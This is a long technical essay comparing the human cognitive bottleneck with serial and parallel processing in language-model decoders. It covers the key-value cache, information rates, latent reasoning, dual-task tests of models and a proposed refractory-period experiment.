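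A separate set of word units, connected only to the keys, would remove the interference. But the network would then have to learn to recognise words twice, and improvements in one set would not carry over to the other. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, derived the cost for a simplified network:

t² ∝ Q / M

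Here t is the number of training steps needed to learn all the tasks, Q is the number of tasks the network can do at once, and M is the number of kinds of input, which equals the number of kinds of response. If M is 9, a network that can do nine tasks at once takes three times as long to train as one that can do only one at a time, because the square root of 9 is 3. The derivation assumes that a designer decides which parts of the network are active for each task. The group also trained ordinary networks on nine tasks, varying how many input features the tasks shared. When the tasks shared more features, the networks developed more similar codes for them and did worse on two tasks at once.

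Learning separate codes can triple the training time, but it then allows nine tasks to be done at once. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, examined this trade-off for an ideal learner that maximises its expected reward. Under a wide range of conditions, it chose shared codes because it could learn them faster and earn rewards sooner, even though separate codes would have been better in the long run.

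The 2017 paper reports that a network's size makes relatively little difference to how many tasks it can run at once without interference. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021) found in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* that even modest sharing between tasks severely limits that number. But Alon, Reichman and colleagues showed in *A graph-theoretic approach to multitasking* that some networks with sparse, random-like connections can multitask well, so the limit also depends on how the connections are arranged.

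It is hard to tell which codes two tasks share in a brain, and the account would be circular if interference were the only evidence of sharing. Musslick and Cohen propose comparing the patterns of neural activity that the tasks produce. They cite evidence that people whose patterns for two tasks become more distinct with practice also get better at doing them together, which is the kind of independent support the account needs. Sharing explains why doing one task at a time would be useful, but it less easily explains why people do this so strictly. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, people did the tasks one at a time even though working in parallel would have earned them more. A defender of the account could answer that the sounds and colours were indirectly linked to the wrong responses, so trying to work in parallel would have caused errors.

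### One body, and a serial program on parallel hardware

A simpler explanation is that a body can't carry out conflicting actions at the same time. An animal can't run towards food and away from a predator at once, so its brain has to choose. A brain that always releases one action at a time would avoid such conflicts, but would also delay some actions that are physically compatible, such as speaking and pressing a key.

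This accounts for a bottleneck in choosing movements, but recalling a word or mentally rotating a letter also has to wait, and neither requires movement. The explanation could still hold if the brain uses the same machinery to choose mental operations. Zylberberg and colleagues assume something like this in their 2013 model, where internal actions, such as deciding what to remember, compete in the same way as movements.

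Daniel Dennett proposed in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that conscious thought is a serial virtual machine (a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another) running on the brain's parallel hardware. In his view, people acquire this software largely through language and culture, including the habit of talking to themselves. Kaj_Sotala notes that Dennett and Dehaene both drew on earlier computer models of thought based on productions, which are if-then rules.

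Four-month-olds appear to show an attentional blink before they have language, which is some evidence that the bottleneck does not come entirely from language. Dennett's proposal is more plausible for deliberate reasoning, such as multiplying 12 by 13, than for a delay of a few hundred milliseconds between a tone and a letter.

### Which reasons could apply to a language model

A decoder generates one token at a time because text is a sequence and developers train the model to predict the next token. This decoding loop runs the same way whether a prompt contains one task or two, and it would exist even if tasks never interfered with each other. Like Dennett's virtual machine, it is a serial program running on parallel hardware, but engineers wrote this one.

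The human body may contribute indirectly to token-by-token decoding in language models. A speaker has one mouth, so speech comes out one word after another, and writing largely follows speech. Models trained on writing inherit that order, but not necessarily the stage at which a person decided what to say.

Any machine must chain dependent steps, since it cannot add 120 and 36 before it has both numbers. Choosing a token also resembles the end of a race between productions, because many candidates compete and the system passes one exact symbol to the next step. A model that has written "120" can read back exactly that number, so small errors in its internal values need not build up. However, the key-value cache also carries forward continuous values, which choosing a token does not correct. If the model writes "130" by mistake, the next step receives the wrong number.

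Of the reasons for a serial stage in humans, shared codes are the most likely to apply inside the network itself. Training uses one set of weights for a huge range of tasks, and the formula suggests that shared codes will usually be the faster solution. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep convolutional networks, which are often used for images. But a language model keeps a separate vector at each position in the text, so it can use the same weights for two tasks at different positions without mixing their activity. The tasks are more likely to collide where both need the same vector, such as the one from which the model computes the next token.

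Such a collision would tend to cause errors, as in the colour-word network without control. For the tasks to queue, the model would also need a mechanism that holds one back while the other proceeds. It might learn one, but training on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that. Training the convolutional networks on tasks separately or together changed how much the tasks shared, which suggests a way to test whether shared codes cause any interference. If the same holds for language models, training one to handle two tasks in a single forward pass should reduce the interference, even though the model would still write its answers one token at a time.

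## What the design of a decoder makes serial and what it leaves parallel

The design of a decoder determines which steps must run in order and which can run at the same time. Researchers can work this out from the network's arithmetic before testing any trained model.

### Layers, tokens and actions

Many current systems also work as agents. Software around the model lets it act, for example by running a search or command, and returns the result as text. Steps can therefore depend on earlier steps at three levels.

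| Level | What needs an earlier result | What can run in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in one forward pass | Each layer needs the output of the layer below | All positions in the prompt and all the numbers in each vector |
| Tokens across passes | Each token depends on the text before it | Scores for every token in the vocabulary |
| Actions of an agent | An action may need the result of an earlier one | Searches or commands that don't depend on each other |

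The order of layers is the most rigid. A model with 80 layers runs all 80 in sequence, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a sum. The number of tokens can vary, so a model that writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before its answer) gets more passes through the layers. The order of actions depends mostly on the task. An agent comparing the weather in Paris and Rome can request both forecasts at once, but an agent that needs a flight number to check for delays must find the number first. Some software allows only one request at a time, but engineers can change that without altering the model.

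*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* treats the layers and the sequence of tokens as two dimensions along which information can flow. The brain separates these dimensions less cleanly, because its recurrent loops both refine its interpretation of the present and keep earlier information active.

The key-value cache connects the two dimensions, but information can move through it only towards higher layers. Suppose a model with 80 layers reaches an intermediate result at layer 60. Later positions can read that result only from layer 61 upwards, which leaves 20 layers to build on it, however much text follows. To make the result available from the first layer, the model has to write it as a token. If the model writes nothing, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is 80 layers, whereas 100 forward passes, each starting from the token that the previous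 one produced, allow a chain of 8,000.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A model would reach this maximum only if every token were equally likely, which would make its output gibberish.

The average information in a choice is its entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the options, where p is each option's probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and ten others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.8 bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use Claude Shannon's estimate that English text contains about one bit per character. At that rate, a token of four or five characters would contain four or five bits.

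A vector inside the network with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, about 7,900 times the maximum for a token. Much of that storage may hold noise or redundant detail rather than information the model uses, but it leaves ample room to represent more than the chosen token, including the alternatives that were not chosen.

The cache is larger still. If each of 80 layers stores 1,024 numbers for a key and 1,024 for a value, every token adds about 2.6 million bits. None of this is new information in Shannon's sense, because anyone with the same model and text could recompute the keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. The cache just saves that computation. Unlike the state of a speaker's brain, the state of an ordinary decoder can therefore be restored from a transcript.

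People also express very little information compared with what their brains process. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second. A typist who writes 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces 10 characters a second, which carry about 10 bits. The estimate leaves out how hard the typist hits each key because that doesn't affect the text.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly, because the rate is also low when they are only taking information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of its possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits a second. Memory champions memorise binary digits at about 5 bits a second and a deck of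 cards at about 18. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that behaviour uses roughly one bit for every 100 million that the senses gather.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high-bandwidth connections, objects to treating action as merely carrying out conscious decisions. It argues that the continuous feedback between senses and muscles is part of conscious experience.

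*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) interprets the low figure as the rate at which people make high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may choose a turn only a few times a second, while trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details. Jiang also notes that the estimates come from behaviour, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. A decoder's output is likewise a poor measure of how much it represents internally.

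The figure also changes with the level of description. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits a second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, cites estimates of 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness. The estimates in Zheng and Meister's own table range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. These differences hardly affect a ratio of 100 million to one, but they make it unwise to treat 10 bits a second as a fixed property of thought and compare it with the bits in a token.

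A low rate doesn't show that processing is serial, because two trains of thought running at once at 5 bits a second each would give the same total as one at 10. Zheng and Meister base their claim that central processing is serial on other evidence, including the psychological refractory period (PRP) and the way chess players consider one line of play at a time.

People and text models also narrow the flow of information at different points. A person's senses take in far more information than their actions express. A text model reads and writes the same kind of tokens, and its widest representations lie between input and output. A long prompt is the nearest equivalent to sensory input. A prompt of 10,000 tokens could contain up to 166,000 bits, and the model produces a single token after reading it.

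### Earlier results that stay available

Human working memory holds only a few items, and they fade within seconds. A decoder writing its 5,000th token can still read the keys and values from its fifth, unless engineers have discarded old entries to save space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the model therefore doesn't need to keep everything it needs active. Its active representations may therefore change more abruptly from one token to the next than a person's thoughts do from moment to moment.

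The contrast isn't absolute, because on some accounts people can also hold an item in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, without continuous activity, and reactivate it in response to a cue. Attention in a language model is mathematically related to this kind of memory, though the model can probably use attention much more reliably than people can use such memory.

In the two-stage account of the attentional blink, a missed target fades or the next item overwrites it. A blink in a decoder with a full cache would need a different cause, because nothing overwrites earlier positions. If the model fails to use an item, it may never have formed a useful representation of that item, or later positions may fail to retrieve the representation.

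Retrieval does involve some competition. Each attention head in a layer combines values from different positions using weights that add up to 1, so a head that weights two items equally can give each at most half the weight. But a layer has several heads, which can attend to different items at the same time, so this is closer to sharing a limited capacity than to waiting in a queue.

The cache is less flexible than human memory in another way. Sergent and colleagues found that a cue given after a faint pattern had disappeared could make people see the pattern more clearly. A late cue can also direct a decoder to an earlier position, but it can't change the vectors stored there, which the model computed before it processed the cue. Any further processing has to happen at the cue's position or later.

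### Waiting for a turn and waiting for a result

The PRP formula assumes that a second stimulus can arrive while the first task occupies the central stage, and that it then has to wait. A decoder has no direct equivalent of the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), because two questions in the same prompt go through the layers on the same schedule. Putting more text between them adds positions, but it doesn't delay one question until the network has finished processing the other.

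The answers still come one after the other. If the first answer takes 20 tokens, the second starts 20 tokens late, which resembles a refractory period. But if the model words the first answer less concisely and takes 30 tokens, the second starts 10 tokens later still. In people, a longer first movement may add little to the second reaction time, as Pashler and Christian's keypress sequences showed. The decoder's delay therefore comes from producing the output, while most of the human delay arises before movement.

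A user can avoid the decoder's wait by sending the two questions as separate requests. Servers routinely process many requests together, using the same weights for all of them. Zheng and Meister ask why chess players can't evaluate many lines of play in parallel. A server can do something like this by having the model continue each line as a separate text. But the model ordinarily can't use intermediate results from one text while continuing another, so this is more like consulting several players than one player thinking about several moves. Two tasks can therefore use the same weights at once, but this doesn't show that a model can handle both in one text without interference.

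Removing the earlier item from a queue lets the later one finish sooner, but removing a step from a chain of dependent steps leaves the next step without the input it needs. People name the letter sooner without the tone task. But if someone working out 12 × 13 skips the multiplication that gives 120, they have nothing to add 36 to. In autoregressive decoding, each token depends on the earlier ones in this second way.

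In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. If each pass yields four tokens on average, a 60-token answer takes 15 runs of the large model instead of 60, and every possible answer remains exactly as probable as before. The number of serial runs of the large model can therefore fall without changing how the tokens depend on each other.

The saving depends on how predictable the text is. The small model can often complete a familiar phrase, but if it predicts a name or number wrongly, the system has to discard the rest of the draft. Expert typists also rely on predictability, and Zheng and Meister note that typists slow down sharply when typing random characters. In both cases, working ahead is easier when the next item contains little new information, though typists may slow down for other reasons too.

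Training could still produce a queue inside a forward pass. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each task needs 25 of them, and the queue starts at layer 10. Two tasks would finish by layer 59, but a third would need layers 60 to 84. The model would have to write more tokens before answering the third task, or it might get it wrong.

### The written token as workspace or as speech

In Dehaene's theory, many processes compete to put one item into a shared workspace, where all of them can then use it. Decoding looks similar, in that every token in the vocabulary receives a score, the system selects one, and all later positions can use it. On this reading, the selected token is the content of the workspace.

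*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* considers it reasonable to count writing and rereading tokens among the ways a model computes with its workspace. On this view, the workspace is "unbounded in serial depth" but interrupted at regular intervals by "a significant bandwidth constraint". Its depth is unbounded because each new token allows another pass through all the layers, until the text becomes too long for the model. Bandwidth is constrained because only the token, which carries at most 16.6 bits, returns to the first layer.

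This reading accounts for how a model can carry out a long calculation, but it has several problems. The user's words enter the network the same way as the model's own, so returning to the input doesn't distinguish what the model selected. Many tokens are commas or fragments of words, which seem too small to be the whole content of a workspace. Sampling can also pick an improbable token by chance. The cache keeps results available that the model never wrote, whereas in the workspace theory unselected information has only limited, temporary effects.

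The written token could instead be like speech that the speaker hears. Someone counting a pile of coins aloud uses each number to keep their place, but is also aware of things they don't mention. Similarly, a language model's workspace, if it has one, could be inside the network. A token would express part of its contents and help direct the next step. This reading better fits the cache and the J-space, whose contents often don't appear in the output.

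However, a decoder depends on writing more than the comparison with speech suggests. A person can stop talking and continue thinking because activity can keep circulating in the brain, but an ordinary decoder stops computing when it stops producing tokens. Its tokens are part of its reasoning as well as a report of it, since a result from a late layer can return to the first layer only through them.

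What counts as a capacity limit depends on which reading is right. If the written token is the content of the workspace, the workspace holds one item at a time by definition, and an experiment could add little. If the token is more like speech, the capacity depends on the internal vectors, not on how many tokens are written at a time. A model should have trouble using an unwritten result in a new way if only written tokens are in the workspace, but should be able to use it flexibly if the workspace is internal and enough layers remain.

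### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers have tried to pass more information from one step to the next. Normally, the chosen token enters the first layer as an embedding, a fixed vector for that token. In latent reasoning, the system instead feeds back a vector that need not correspond to any single token. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) explains that later steps can still read all the earlier ones through the cache. The model typically returns to ordinary tokens for its final answer.

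One such method, Coconut, takes these vectors from the model's own internal states. According to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), Coconut gradually replaces more of the written reasoning with vectors during training. A related approach uses "soft" tokens, which blend the embeddings of several likely tokens. If a model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input could be 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times that of "multiply". Ordinary sampling would use only one of the two embeddings. *ThinkRouter* (2026) describes a system that switches between soft and ordinary tokens as it reasons.

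*MUX* (2026) treats the limit of one token per step as a bandwidth constraint. Its method trains each vector to represent several written reasoning steps. The training target is a sum of the tokens in those steps, weighted by position. The method outperformed strong token-based and vector-based reasoning systems on two search benchmarks. This suggests that sending one token at a time can limit performance when a problem requires searching through many possibilities.

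Reasoning in vectors also causes difficulties. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* points out that a model's output vectors differ from the embeddings that its first layer learned to read. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reports that reasoning in vectors is often unstable and hard to inspect or correct, and proposes converting the vectors into a new set of discrete tokens. We would expect this instability if choosing a definite symbol prevents small errors from building up, as von Neumann's argument implies. But it could also occur because training provides no clear target for each vector.

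*Thinking Without Words* suggests that a model can reason just as efficiently with abstract tokens that aren't ordinary words. If so, part of the benefit of latent reasoning may come from avoiding the wordiness of natural language, not from the greater bandwidth of vectors.

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, holds that vectors let models explore several candidate paths at once. This would relax the limit of one content at a time if the paths stay separate. If they blend, the result might be the kind of mix-up that Zylberberg and colleagues described, in which activity from two links no longer shows which stimulus belongs to which response.

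Passing latent vectors between steps instead of tokens can carry more information, but the steps still have to run in order because each vector depends on the ones before it. Training can even become more serial than it is with written solutions, whose tokens are known in advance and can be processed in parallel. Latent vectors don't exist until the model computes them, so training often has to produce them one after another.

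## Behavioural tests of language models under double load

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run a PRP or attentional blink experiment on a text, vision-language or video model. The most similar tests put two demands in one prompt and count errors, without varying the gap between the demands.

A model's errors can suggest why it struggles with two tasks at once, though they rarely show the order in which it did things. If the tasks queue, the first should be unharmed, and extra processing should restore performance on the second. If they share a limited resource, making either task harder should harm the other, even if the two have nothing in common. If the model confuses similar items, its wrong answers should come from elsewhere in the prompt, and making the items less alike should help.

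### Counting with a second task

The closest existing test is a counting experiment in Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026). They gave 205 models rows of identical symbols and asked them to count the symbols. Models typically counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. Letting models reason before answering did not change the median. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a note made partway through a row of identical symbols can't be tied to the place it refers to.

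They then put another task before the row and asked for its answer first and the count second. Two control conditions added text but little work. One was a grid with its answer printed in the prompt, and the other was a passage with a question about one stated fact. In the pointer chain, each item gives the location of the next. In the rule tasks, the model applied a stated rule to a row or grid at 60% of the largest size it could handle without a second task. The table shows the counting limit as a percentage of the limit without a second task, averaged over five runs.

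| Other task | Claude Sonnet 5: counting limit | Claude Sonnet 5: other task correct | Gemini 3.7 Flash: counting limit | Gemini 3.7 Flash: other task correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with printed answer | 93% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Reading question | 90% | 100% | 103% | 100% |
| Pointer chain | 67% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Rule on a row | 92% | 91% | 108% | 89% |
| Rule on a grid | 89% | 65% | 81% | 92% |

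The pointer chain lowered Claude's limit from 95 symbols to about 63 in every run, although Claude followed the chain correctly each time. A queue would produce this pattern, but so would a shared resource that the chain used first. With the grid, by contrast, Claude counted about as well as in the controls but got a third of the grids wrong, despite writing a median of about 800 reasoning tokens. If the tasks had queued in the order of the prompt, counting should not have made Claude less accurate on the grid. Gemini's limit was lower with the grid than with the printed answer, but not reliably so.

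The controls and repetitions were essential. In single runs, the row rule seemed to lower the limit by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude, but the effect disappeared over five runs. In the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, the two controls alone roughly halved the limit. Dai and Fan conclude that one task in each model gives some evidence of interference, which may or may not come from a shared resource.

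### Extra work or extra text

A second task also makes the prompt longer and messier, which can itself cause errors. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried to separate this effect from that of doing two tasks. They scattered sums among the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". In one condition the model solved the sums and then answered a question about the sentence. In another it saw the same text but ignored the sums. Some sentences were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender, so a model that relied on general knowledge instead of grammar would misread them.

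In four of the seven models, ignoring the sums caused about as many errors as solving them, so the jumbled text explains the errors. Three older OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini) misread more implausible sentences when they solved the sums than when they ignored them, though o3-mini and o4-mini still scored near 100%. The 14 people whose data the researchers kept showed a similar tendency. Their accuracy on implausible sentences was 92% without sums, 84% when they ignored the sums and 75% when they solved them. For plausible sentences, the figures were 95%, 88% and 82%. The extra errors in the three models look more like the effect of a shared resource than confusion with the sums, because the wrong readings came from general knowledge. But the models might also have followed the grammar less closely after a long calculation, since errors were most common with 30-digit numbers.

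Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found that a second task had mostly small effects on five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on maths problems stayed at about 88% when the models also had to remember three words, but fell to 82% when they counted keywords and to 85% when they did extra arithmetic. On a harder analogy task, all three second tasks lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points. Shuffling statements across the maths problems in a prompt lowered accuracy far more, from about 90% to 55%. Prompts with a second task also tended to be longer, so the small losses may come partly from the added length.

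*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports a much larger drop in tests that combined ordinary tasks with instructions about how to format the answer. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 93% of single maths problems without a formatting instruction, but only 27% of chains of three problems with one. Chaining the problems could account for some of this drop. If a chain counts as correct only when all three answers are right, and errors are independent, o4-mini should solve about 80% of chains (0.93³) even without the instruction. The gap between 80% and 27% is still large. For two other models, accuracy fell from 88–94% to 61–78%, and chaining alone could explain most of that.

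### Several answers in one forward pass

A single forward pass can prepare answers to more than one task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that mixed addition examples with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish. The prompt ended with a new sum, such as 91 + 83, without indicating which form to use. Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. It had evidently worked out the sum and several ways of expressing it before writing anything.

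The researchers also trained a small model on prompts that each contained examples of only one task, such as copying the second character of a string or copying the sixth. When they then mixed examples of those two tasks equally in one prompt, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%, even though it hadn't been trained on mixed prompts.

After the first token, however, a model tends to continue with only one of the tasks, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". This looks like a bottleneck, but ordinary probability is enough to explain it. The first token changes how likely each task is:

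P(task | prompt, first token) ∝ P(first token | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

If the model samples "one", the answer can't be in digits, French or Spanish, because none of those answers begins with "one". That leaves English as the only possible task, even if its probability was 13% before sampling, and no limit on processing is needed to explain this. Two answers that began with the same token would both remain possible until they diverged.

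The prompt also asks for only one answer, and probabilities must add up to 100%, so a gain for one task means a loss for the others. The experiment therefore resembles Hommel's finding that several responses can be active in a person before one is selected. It doesn't test whether a model can answer two separate questions.

Some methods relax the limit of one output token per pass. Xiong and colleagues point to "superposed decoding", a method by Shen and colleagues that continues several texts at once by blending the embeddings of their latest tokens. *SuperThoughts* (2026) describes a model that reads and writes its reasoning two tokens at a time, which halves the number of passes, and returns to single tokens when its confidence is low. Neither method tests two competing tasks, because superposed decoding produces alternative continuations of one prompt and *SuperThoughts* speeds up one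 line of reasoning.

### Confusing items that look alike

Memory tests have a longer history. In the n-back task, people see a stream of letters and indicate whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to an early version of ChatGPT. Later studies found that language models, like people, get worse as n grows. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found a simpler explanation than memory limits for some failures, which was that weaker models partly misunderstood the task or drifted away from its rule.

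*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) controlled for such drift and tested 15 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match the current one but at the wrong distance. In the 2-back task, a typical model wrongly accepted 79% of lures that were one place off, but 4% of other non-matching letters.

The models still had the information they needed. A simple classifier applied to their internal vectors could distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly, even though the models' own answers barely did. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads most important for the task had usually still attended to the right letter. Sharpening those heads' attention hardly helped. Weakening the traces of the other letters helped in 42 of 43 comparisons, and it made the largest model better at 3-back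 than it normally was at 2-back.

This is good evidence of confusion between similar items. It partly resembles the human bottleneck, since the model holds information that it fails to use in its answer. But nothing suggests that the model can't use the information until another task finishes. Other letters distort the decision, and removing their traces fixes much of the problem without giving the model any extra time.

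Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found similar confusion in long lists. Their prompts repeatedly updated the values of up to 46 labelled entries, as a medical record might list a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125. Models had to give each entry's latest value. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled, and at first the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same entry. Telling models to ignore the old values helped little. In people, by contrast, performance on such tasks usually levels off after a certain amount of interference.

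Wang and Sun argue that all these failures occur because a single resource runs out. Part of their evidence is that lengthening each value from one word to ten reduced accuracy below 40% in every model. That drop could occur without a shared resource. If a model gets each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the whole value must be correct, it will get ten-word values right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

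The better evidence comes from prompts of constant length, which always updated 46 entries but varied how many the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick reported nearly 100% of the values correctly when it had to track two entries, but fewer than 5% when it had to track all 46. Old values alone can't explain this drop, because each entry had the same number of them in both cases. The entries may compete for a shared resource while the model reads, or the growing list of answers may cause confusion while it writes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by saving the cache after the model reads the list, then asking for each entry in a separate continuation. If accuracy stayed low, the problem would have occurred during reading.

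### Crowded images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have trouble representing several objects without mixing up their features. To distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, a system has to record which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Codes that several objects share can leave the pairing unclear, as with the links that Zylberberg and colleagues described. People can avoid this by attending to one object at a time.

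Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, traced many failures in counting and locating objects to the binding problem. They found that these failures closely resemble the errors people make when the brain has time only for a rapid first pass. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models have a binding mechanism that uses an object's position as an index to its features, and that errors occur when this mechanism fails. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), models still perform markedly worse than the brain when objects are crowded or share features.

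In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to fail on the visual tasks that take people longest. They argue that the models cannot work through an image step by step. If so, the limit is nearly the opposite of a human bottleneck. People handle crowded scenes slowly because they use a serial stage, whereas a model that processes everything at once mixes the objects up.

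Writing reasoning tokens can give a model some of the missing steps. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) used the number of these tokens as a rough equivalent of reaction time. Models looked for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, a search that takes people longer as the display gets larger. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each additional letter. When colour alone identified the target, it used no more tokens for larger displays. With 32 letters, the older GPT-4o and o4-mini performed at chance in the harder search, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time.

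Wick also asked these two newer models to count between one and four Ts among Ls. People who have found one target often miss others, somewhat as in the attentional blink, except that here they can keep looking. The models showed no such tendency and gave the exact number on 99% and 97% of trials. The search did take more steps, with GPT-5.5 using over a thousand tokens per trial in the most crowded displays.

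The measure has a serious weakness because Claude Opus 4.8 sets its own reasoning length. It usually wrote only about five tokens in these searches, but that doesn't show that it searched in parallel, since the work may have happened inside a few forward passes. On one of Wick's tasks it wrote almost nothing and performed at chance, while GPT-5.5 wrote much more and was always right. Researchers therefore need to measure errors and tokens together.

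Results from some other visual tests could easily be mistaken for an attentional blink. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adapts experiments in which people busy counting fail to notice something unexpected. It reports that models given a specific task leave out safety hazards that they can report when asked an open-ended question. But a model may still have information about the hazard and leave it out because the task didn't ask for it. Asking about the hazard afterwards, on the same trial, would help show whether the model had lost that information or just not reported it.

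A model might miss a target in a video for reasons unrelated to an earlier target. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues made videos in which each frame looks like noise and shapes appear only through changes over time. People recognised more than 98% of them, while the models recognised none. A blink experiment would first have to show that the model can report a single target at the same speed, a condition that the youngest infants in Lee and colleagues' study didn't meet.

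### Thinking while speaking

Spoken-language models face a practical version of the two-task problem. They need to reason before they answer, but a long silence makes conversation awkward. *STITCH* (2025) deals with this by alternating fixed-length chunks of silent reasoning, text and speech in a single stream of tokens. The model generates speech faster than the audio plays, so it can write the next chunk of reasoning while the listener hears the previous chunk of speech.

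Suppose each chunk of speech takes 2 seconds to play, and the model needs 0.5 seconds to write the text and speech tokens for the next one. That leaves 1.5 seconds for reasoning, enough for 120 tokens at 80 tokens per second. The listener hears continuous speech, although the model never writes a reasoning token and a speech token at the same time.

Alternating between reasoning and speech is scheduling, not evidence of a central bottleneck. Engineers set the chunk length and trained the model to alternate, so the wait for the next chunk of speech is the same whether the reasoning is easy or hard. In people, a harder choice in the first task delays the second response, even when one response is spoken and the other is made by hand. A drawback of the schedule is that the model may have to start speaking before it has finished reasoning.

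A design with parallel streams would produce a reasoning token and a speech token in every pass, so the model would not need to alternate between them, but the two tasks might still interfere. If harder reasoning still made the speech worse, and more passes restored it, the streams would probably be competing for a shared resource inside the network. If the speech was unaffected, a single stream would have had to alternate only because it outputs one token per pass.

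### A refractory-period experiment for a decoder

The same idea could give a decoder something like a reaction time. In the following design, each step of the text has three tokens. The first is an incoming symbol, usually a blank. The model fills the other two, one for a letter task and one for a number task. In each, it can write an intermediate result, a final answer or a dash. Because each task has its own place in every step, the model can write for one without first finishing the other.

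In the letter task, the prompt contains a random table that pairs letters, and the model has to follow it four times from a given letter. If the table leads from K to D, D to R, R to B and B to M, the correct answer for K is M. The number task uses a table of numbers in the same way. Each trial uses new tables, so the model cannot memorise answers. The letter arrives first and the number one or six steps later, so the SOA is 3 or 18 tokens. The reaction time is the number of steps from the start of a stimulus to the correct final answer.

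Suppose that reading a stimulus takes one step, the four look-ups take four, and giving the answer takes one. Each task then takes six steps alone. Researchers could make the number harder to read by spelling it out in pieces over three steps, which adds two steps before the model can identify it. They could make the decision harder by adding two look-ups. Applying the logic that Pashler used for people gives these predictions, in steps:

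| What happens inside the model | First task, SOA of 1 step | Second task, SOA of 1 step | With harder reading | With harder decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tasks don't interfere | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Decisions queue | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Decisions share capacity equally | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Reading and decisions both queue | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

At an SOA of six steps, every row predicts six steps for the second task, or eight with either harder reading or a harder decision. With a central queue, the second answer would be late only at the short SOA. Harder reading would add nothing there, while a harder decision would add its full two steps. The first task would be unaffected, and the time of its answer distinguishes a queue from equal sharing.

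Confusion between the tasks would appear mainly as wrong answers, such as a result from the other task's table. These errors should be more common when both tasks use letters, and the SOA should matter less than the similarity between the tasks. Since a decoder keeps a separate vector for each position, confusion or no interference seems more likely than a queue.

A version of the test with only one place to write per step would show how much delay comes from output alone. Two tasks with four look-ups each would have to take turns, as thinking and speaking do in *STITCH*, so a delay would appear even if the network could make both decisions at once. A delay would suggest a central queue only if it remained when the model had two places to write. Researchers would also need trials in which the model sees both stimuli but does only one task, to rule out an effect of the extra text.

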